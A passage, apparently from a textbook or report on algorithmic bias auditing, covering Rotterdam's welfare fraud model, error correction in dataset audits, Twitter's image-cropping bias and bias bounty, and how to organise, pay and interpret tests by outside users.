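The city did not release the labels, so outsiders could not calculate error rates or check whether young people broke the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find violations in 21% of cases, checks on people the model selected would find them in about 32%, which is a weak justification for the disparities.

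Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the script. The city changed the model's features four times before suspending the model in 2021. After the investigation, it accepted the overall findings and agreed that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have foreseen the problem before it used the model, by examining the list of features and the history of Dutch welfare policy behind them. Features such as language courses, neighbourhood and past partners reflect old suspicions about migrants and single mothers. This check is cheap and needs no access to the model, and it would have raised the right questions. It can't show how much each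 feature matters, though. Whether a recipient was single, for example, had little effect on the score.

### Which features are acceptable

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, asked a committee of two people from ombudsman's offices, two academics and a city alderman to judge 17 of Rotterdam's features. Their advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), has no legal force, but other cities can use it as a starting point.

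| Acceptable under strict conditions | Not acceptable |
|---|---|
| Age | Sex |
| Missed appointments with the city | Postcode or neighbourhood |
| Reminders to send in information | Low literacy |
| Taking part in a work programme | Number of children |
| Type of household | ADHD |
| Lower benefit because of shared housing costs | Visits to a psychologist |
| | Assertiveness |
| | Professional appearance |
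| | Sector of work experience |
| | Reason for an appointment |
| | Type of contact with the city |

The committee rejected low literacy and postcode because they can stand in for a person's origin, and assertiveness because it depends on the caseworker's opinion. Work experience goes out of date as the job market changes, but a missed appointment is reasonably connected to whether someone is cooperating. The committee considered banning every characteristic that people cannot choose, but concluded that it is hard to decide which characteristics to ban. People cannot choose their age, yet the city has good reason to exempt pensioners from these checks, and many people have little choice about where they live.

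El Aazani and colleagues would allow more features if the city used the scores to offer help, since people with low literacy may need it to fill in the forms correctly. They also recommended continuing random checks, which provide data that the model has not influenced. Finally, they recommended using a simpler model so that the city can explain its decisions to the people it selects.

Judging features one at a time is not enough, so a city that follows the committee's list still has to check which groups the permitted features reveal in combination and whether its data are good enough to use them. The committee accepted household type, but in Lighthouse Reports' tests, living with several housemates helped raise a typical migrant worker's score. It also accepted age, the feature for which Rotterdam's data were least adequate.

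### Collections too large to read

Rotterdam's records fit in a spreadsheet, but image and language models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or documents that nobody has labelled by group, so auditors use software to label them. The software's errors can distort the audit's results, especially for small groups.

Suppose a collection contains 900,000 pictures of men and 100,000 of women, and a classifier mislabels 5% of each. It will label 95,000 women correctly and 45,000 men as women. The collection then appears to be 14% female instead of 10%, and almost a third of the "women" are men. If the auditor knows the error rates, the correction is simple:

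true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10.

Lafargue and colleagues account for such errors in their statistical test. They had three people label 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 celebrity photographs by sex and skin type, then used these labels to train and check classifiers. The classifiers' labels for sex were right 97% of the time for men and 95% for women. For one darker skin type, they were right for 93% of the faces classified as male but only 85% of those classified as female. The test randomly changes a share of the labels that matches these error rates, compares the groups, and repeats this many times. The auditor reports a difference only if the median p-value is low enough. Like the formula, the test works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rate in the rest of the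 collection as in the part people checked.

Text scans usually count words, which can be ambiguous. A search for "black" finds mentions of cars and coffee as well as people. Filters that developers use to clean text can also change who is represented in it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined a list of banned words that the creators of a widely used collection of web pages had applied as a filter. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with 6% of those in white-aligned English. An auditor who scans only the finished collection will not see what was removed.

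*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) compared a scan of training data with the behaviour of models trained on the same data. The researchers used software to mark more than 276 million figures in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images and to label their apparent sex and ethnicity. Men and people who looked black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately often with content about crime. The researchers then measured gender bias in CLIP, which links images and text, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. How often men and women appeared with a given concept in the data explained 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias across concepts.

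That is a strong relationship, but it leaves at least 30% of the variation unexplained. It is also a correlation, so both the data and the models' behaviour might reflect something else about a concept, such as how people write captions. Software labelled the data, and its mistakes could have weakened or strengthened the relationship.

### From the data to the model's behaviour

Suppose that in a bank's records, low income and certain postcodes predict default equally well, and almost everyone with a low income lives in those postcodes. One model may learn to rely on income and another on postcode. Both will be equally accurate on the bank's records, but the second will refuse well-paid people who live in those postcodes. An auditor can't tell from the data which model the bank is using, where it sets its cut-off, or how staff respond to the scores.

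Even balanced data don't prove that a model is fair. If the bank's auditor has access to the model, they can test it on cases in which income and postcode predict opposite outcomes. If they also have the training code, they can change the suspect part of the data, retrain the model and compare the results, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the label. The results may differ partly by chance, so it is best to train several models on each version of the data. This is easy for a decision tree, but for the largest language models even one more training run costs more than almost any auditor could pay.

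## Testing by outside users

Auditors who test decision records, collect photographs or alter résumés must decide in advance which groups to compare. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) points out that such a study can't reveal a bias nobody thought to look for. People who use a system every day don't choose groups in advance, and they sometimes notice faults that developers and professional auditors have missed. Twitter's photo-cropping tool is a useful example because users, the company and entrants in a public contest all examined the same model.

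### The complaints about Twitter's cropping tool

From 2018, Twitter used a model to decide which part of a large photograph to show in people's feeds. The model was trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people look first, and the software cropped the photograph around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a black colleague and noticed that the preview favoured his face, even when he swapped their positions. Other users then ran their own tests. Many made a picture with Barack Obama at one end, the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other and a large blank space between them, so that the preview had room for only one face. The preview seemed to show McConnell whichever end he was at. Some users also complained that previews showed women's chests or legs instead of their faces.

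In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 11,323 tweets about the case from 10,160 people. They labelled a sample by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. About 69% of the tweets were mainly emotional reactions, 10% offered evidence and 6% proposed an explanation or a further test. Only 6% of the participants posted more than once. Few people did any testing, but Li and colleagues argue that the outrage also mattered because it drew the attention that made the company respond.

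Another case in their study supports this. Portrait AI, a phone app that redraws photographs as old European paintings, often made people of colour look white. Almost three quarters of the tweets about it included examples, though many people were only sharing their portraits. The press took little notice, and at the time of the study the developer had only added an apology to the app's description.

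Some users pointed out that Obama and McConnell also differ in their smiles and glasses, so pictures of the two politicians are weak evidence of racial bias. One user ran a more careful test with 92 comparisons of standard portraits on white backgrounds, and the model chose black faces more often.

### Twitter's own measurements

Twitter had tested the model for bias before using it. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff combined faces from two groups in one image and recorded which face the model chose, repeating this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. But with 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. If the model chose white faces over black ones 54% of the time, this test had about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

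After the complaints, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger test. They used 2,788 photographs of black and white celebrities and took each person's sex and ethnic group from the public database Wikidata. For each pair of groups, they picked one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which person the model selected. They repeated this 10,000 times. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results as differences from an even split. The table shows these results converted to shares and impact ratios.

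| Comparison | Share of crops | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% women, 42% men | 0.72 |
| White and black people | 54% white, 46% black | 0.85 |
| White and black women | 57% white, 43% black | 0.75 |
| White and black men | 52% white, 48% black | 0.92 |

The complaints about race were right on average, but the racial gap was much larger among women than among men. The model's gap in favor of women over men was also larger than its gap in favor of white people.

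Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, which covers only the random choice of pairs. The collection had 213 photographs of white women, so each one appeared in about 47 comparisons. If the photographs are a sample of all the pictures people might post, a standard formula gives margins of about 4.5 points for the comparison of women and three points for the comparison of men, so the two-point gap among men could be due to chance.

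The gap also depended on how Yee and colleagues combined the photographs. When they scored each photograph separately and compared the scores, the preference for white women almost disappeared and the preference among men reversed. They suggest that the model may respond to contrast, since light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of the photographs. This would also explain why the user got the opposite result on white backgrounds. They call the explanation speculative and say it wouldn't excuse the disparity.

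They did not confirm the complaint about women's bodies. In 100 photographs of each sex, the model cropped away from the head at most three times, usually to show something like the number on a sports shirt. The pattern was similar for women and men, though a sample this small could miss a rare fault.

Twitter's automatic cropping would still have had a problem if it had cut people from different groups at equal rates. When several people in a photograph have nearly the same score, a tiny difference determines who is cut from the preview, and everyone who posts that photograph gets the same crop. Twitter concluded that people should choose their own crops, and in May 2021 it began showing photographs of standard proportions in full.

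### The bias bounty

The study covered only race and sex, and Yee told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that even its treatment of race was "very overly simplified". Twitter therefore held a bias bounty, a contest with cash prizes for documented evidence of unfair behaviour. Software companies have long run similar contests for security flaws. In its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), Twitter gave entrants the model and its code from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and asked for measurements and an explanation of the harm. More than 30 individuals and teams entered.

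Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He tested Twitter's image-cropping model on generated faces. According to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), the model favoured faces that looked young, slim, light-skinned and stereotypically feminine.

The second prize went to Halt AI, a University of Toronto startup, which showed that the model rarely chose people with white hair in pictures of several faces. Halt AI also studied group photographs that included people with disabilities. NBC's *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* reports that the model had also learned to ignore people who wore headscarves or used wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, who came third, compared memes in two languages and showed that the model favored English text over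 Arabic script. Two more prizes went to an entry that found that the model favored emojis with lighter skin and to one that showed how adding a border to a picture prevents the cropping.

Twitter sorted people only by race and sex in its own comparison, so it could not have found the biases involving age, disability, headscarves or script, however many photographs it used. It also received entries about veterans and about problems in the Global South.

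The contest allowed little time to check these results. Entrants had a week, and Twitter's staff had less than 48 hours to read and grade the entries. Kulynych said his entry had many limitations, but he thought it better to hear about a possible harm early than to leave the software in use for years while someone collected rigorous proof. Several entrants reported similar harms, which gives those findings some extra support.

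The results can also be hard to interpret. Verő's *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, another outside test, found that the model favoured expensive objects over cheap ones but cheap rooms over expensive ones. This is evidence that the model responds to something related to wealth, but not that it consistently favours the rich.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, praised the contest's openness but criticised its scale. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, says that the cropping model was relatively unimportant and that anyone could already test it by posting pictures. Opening the model that orders people's feeds would have been a much bigger step. The five winners shared $7,000, which Kayser-Bril puts at about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and about 25 other entrants received nothing. A member of Twitter's ethics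 team said that the company would have taken a year to find the same biases. Kayser-Bril argues that companies pay far more for reports of security flaws because regulators and customers punish data breaches, and that they have no comparable reason to pay for reports of bias.

### Who notices a fault

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), by Shen, DeVos and colleagues, examines 15 cases in which ordinary users detected or investigated harmful algorithmic behaviour while using a platform. DeVos and colleagues then ran interviews, diary studies and workshops and, according to Li and colleagues, found that people's own experience of social bias strongly guided how they searched for such behaviour.

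Users' own experience can reveal harms that are hard to define in advance. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people with disabilities reviewed images from AI image generators. The participants noticed that the images mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs and made them look sad, lonely or incapable. An auditor who only counted how often disabled people appeared would have missed this.

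A simple calculation shows how much recruitment matters. Suppose that only members of a group that makes up 3% of users can notice a fault, and that each of them does so with probability 0.3. A tester chosen at random then has a probability of 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009 of finding it. If each of n testers independently has a probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

The chance that at least one of 50 random testers finds the problem is 1 − 0.991^50, or about 36%. For 15 testers from the group, it is 1 − 0.7^15, or more than 99%. It would take about 590 random testers to match the chance with those 15.

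Testers who belong to the affected group may still miss a fault if they lack the relevant experience. Suppose a fault affects blind people only when they apply for a job with a screen reader, which reads a page aloud. If only one in ten blind people has applied this way, 15 blind testers chosen without regard to experience have only a 37% chance of finding the fault. An auditor should therefore recruit testers for their relevant experience as well as their group membership.

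The formula also assumes that testers search independently. If all 15 try the same thing because they read the same instructions, their combined chance may be little better than one person's.

### Organising a test

An organised test turns this kind of noticing into evidence that an auditor can check:

1. Recruit people with relevant experience, including several from each group that the system might treat badly.
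2. Explain what the system does, what the testers should report, how much they will earn and how they can stop.
3. Let them explore freely, then guide them towards groups or uses that nobody has covered.
4. Record every input and output, the version of the system and the tester's explanation.
5. Group the reports that describe the same fault, and keep those that only one person made.
6. Test each serious report on new cases to measure how often the fault occurs.

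Companies often recruit testers through general crowdwork websites. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), Deng and colleagues found that staff at companies that involve users in audits struggled to guide crowdworkers and to turn their reports into improvements. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), about a project with teachers in Hawai'i, notes that few researchers have designed auditing tools for particular communities and the harms they experience.

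Recruiting testers for their experience can achieve little if the briefing doesn't ask them to use it. For *WeAudit*, Deng and colleagues first watched 11 people test the image generator Stable Diffusion. The testers had more to say about places they had lived in and jobs they knew, but ten of them drew on their own lives only after the researchers told them to.

Examples of harmful output helped these testers get started, but could also narrow their search. Two testers read only the first few examples and then mostly tried variations on those. Deng and colleagues therefore built a system that offers three random examples at a time from a collection of 50, gives priority to topics the tester hasn't reported on, and shows which groups other testers have neglected.

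The same system lets testers compare the results of two requests side by side to check a suspicion. One of the 11 testers had asked for "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S." and "in Africa" to see what changed. On the reporting form, testers describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected picture would look like. The question about corrections is there mainly because the answer often reveals what the tester objected to. One tester noticed that pictures of "poor people" all showed the same style of dress but couldn't explain why that seemed wrong.

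Forty-five people used the system over three weeks, and ten specialists from companies that develop generative AI judged it, based partly on the users' reports. The specialists found the reports insightful and could imagine using the system in their own work. The study evaluated the system as a whole, so it can't show how much each feature contributed.

*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that tests without a real user or any memory of earlier exchanges can miss harms that arise as a system adapts to someone. Testers of an assistant that remembers past conversations should therefore include people who have used it for months. The auditor needs permission to record their conversations, which may be very private.

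The overlap between teams' reports gives a rough idea of how many faults remain to be found. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and a second, working separately, finds 15, and 10 faults appear in both reports. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to miss the faults that are hardest to notice.

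### Help from AI

Language models can suggest tests and write up the results, which speeds up testing but may reduce the testers' own contribution. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested a shopping chatbot both with and without AI assistance. The AI tools proposed ways to provoke a failure, pointed out possible failures in the chatbot's answers and drafted the reports. With this help, the average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of approaches.

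However, the suggestions also influenced what people tried next, and testers often accepted the tools' assessments and drafts with little change. If an auditor has recruited people for their unusual experience, relying on the tools could replace their judgement with that of a model, which may have the same blind spots as the system under test. A sensible compromise is to let people search and write down their own impressions before offering suggestions. The increase measures how well people can provoke failures, not how often ordinary shoppers encounter them.

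### Disagreement about what is harmful

Testers and auditors also have to decide which reports describe real harms and which to deal with first. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, then choose between two actions in everyday situations. They searched for situations where the choices differed between groups and found 506. They showed 500 American adults two of these situations at a time and asked which one more urgently deserved a review for bias.

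The participants made 8,010 choices. When different people judged the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Their combined ranking still contained some information, since 36 situations received clearly high priority and 34 clearly low priority, while random choices would have produced about 17 such situations in total. Participants gave higher priority to situations with serious consequences and to those in which every character from a group made the same choice. For race and gender, the size of the gap made almost no difference to the priority they gave.

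The written explanations show that participants tended to dismiss gaps that matched what they already believed about a group, which is a serious weakness in this method. In one situation, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Participants gave the lowest priority to gaps involving gender identity, such as a situation in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Non-binary people might well object to being portrayed so uniformly, but their views can easily be outnumbered in a general sample.

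Participants' group memberships also seemed to influence their explanations. One participant wrote "us Conservatives are patient" about one situation and suggested that liberals were "too lazy" in another. A few comments aren't enough to tell how common this was, so an auditor who wanted to measure it would have to show the same cases to enough people from each group and compare their judgements.

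Averaging everyone's judgements can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 100 people rate an image, and ten of them belong to the group it shows. If eight of those ten and 18 of the other 90 find it harmful, the overall share is 26%, and a majority vote would classify the image as not harmful. Reporting the groups separately gives 80% for the group shown and 20% for everyone else. Ten people are too few for a precise figure, so the auditor should recruit more members of that group.

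Members of a group often disagree about whether an image is harmful, and agreement among them does not settle the question. But an auditor can learn from that agreement whose objections a majority vote would override. Deng and colleagues address this problem partly by asking other people whether they can understand why the tester found a result harmful, a question they can answer without sharing the tester's view. Practitioners told them that an unusual report might be an important signal, especially when it comes from a marginalised group.

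### From reports to rates

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often a system fails. Suppose a service has 90,000 users in group A and 10,000 in group B, and that a fault affects 2% of A and 10% of B. If one affected person in 20 complains, the company receives 90 complaints from A and 50 from B, although members of B are five times as likely to be affected. Differences in how readily people complain can make the counts more misleading.

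In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson reported that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times as high as his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others described similar experiences. These complaints alone could not establish a gap between men's and women's limits, because couples with equal limits had little reason to post about them. About a year and a half later, New York's financial regulator found no illegal discrimination and blamed poor management of the card's launch. Critics questioned the regulator's methods, so its finding may not settle the question.

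An auditor can treat a report as a hypothesis and test it on new cases. To test the report about headscarves, an auditor could photograph each person with and without one, put the two pictures side by side in random order and count how often the model chooses the uncovered head. An 80% chance of detecting a 54% to 46% split requires about 1,200 independent pairs. The auditor should leave out the pictures that testers submitted, because testers mostly submit cases in which the system failed.

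Software can also extend a tester's judgement to more cases than anyone could read. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports that Lam and colleagues found people without technical training could lead investigations of entire systems if they had suitable tools. It describes their system, in which the tester labels a small sample of texts and the software estimates how that person would label the rest of the dataset. The auditor can then measure how often the model and the tester disagree. The result depends on the accuracy of those estimates, so the tester should check a random sample of them.

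Some faults are serious enough to fix without measuring how often they occur. In 2019 an art project called ImageNet Roulette let people upload photographs and see how a model trained on the image collection ImageNet would label them. Some people received racist or sexist labels, and the collection's maintainers removed about 600,000 images from it.

### Prizes and pay

A contest's scoring rules influence what entrants look for. In its contest, Twitter gave extra points to reports of harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, told Tech Brew that this discourages work on small groups, such as trans people, who sometimes suffer the worst harms.

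The objection is sound, though Twitter's rules partly offset the problem. Entrants earned points for explaining how a harm affects a community, and apparently for considering more than one marginalised group. The organisers also added honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low to win. A simpler solution would be to score severity by the share of a group affected rather than the number of people. A fault that affects 40% of a group of 10,000 (4,000 people) would then score higher than one that affects 1% of a group of a million (10,000 people). Reserving some prizes for faults that affect small groups would also help.

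Prizes are a poor way to pay for work whose result nobody can predict. If Twitter had divided its $7,000 in prize money equally among 30 entrants, each would have received about $230 for work that may have taken days. Hourly pay removes the risk of working for nothing, so people who can't afford that risk can take part. Alexander and colleagues paid each participant $3, or about $19 an hour. But their participants only compared short descriptions, and people who contribute rare knowledge or spend weeks on a test should earn more.

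Paying testers doesn't remove the distress of reading abuse about their own group, or of having to invent it. Park and colleagues suggest that AI tools can reduce this burden by proposing the harmful requests, although testers still have to read the answers. Auditors can also warn testers about the content, let them skip tasks without losing pay and keep sessions short. The people best placed to recognise an insult are often the ones it hurts most, so auditors can at least avoid asking them to find problems that others have already documented.

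### What companies choose to open

Companies decide which models to open to testers, and they may choose ones that can't embarrass them much. Twitter had partly stopped using its cropping model three months before it held a contest to find bias in the model. The contest was also a one-off, and under its rules Twitter would close any reports of bias sent to its regular security programme as "Not Applicable".

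Later events have covered more important systems. Park and colleagues mention one at the DEF CON hacker conference where more than 2,000 people tested chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Nonprofits have begun to organise contests too. Humane Intelligence announced a series of ten bias bounties with support from Google.org. The first offered $10,000 in prizes for models that predict whether a request will make a chatbot give a biased, false or misleading answer. Independent organisers can choose their own questions but still need money and access to the systems.

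Users can sometimes test a system without permission. They discovered the cropping problem by posting pictures. This works when anyone can query the system and see its results. A rejected job applicant, however, usually sees neither their own score nor other applicants' results, so outside testers can do little unless the employer cooperates or is legally required to give them access.

Some harms also follow from what a company wants its system to do. Kulynych cites an algorithm that spreads clickbait because it maximises engagement. A company that runs a bounty may willingly fix a cropping error but reject a report that its business model is the problem. Costanza-Chock therefore regards bounties as a small step and argues that companies also need internal teams to check each stage of development, and that regulators and independent auditors should examine the systems companies would rather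 keep closed.
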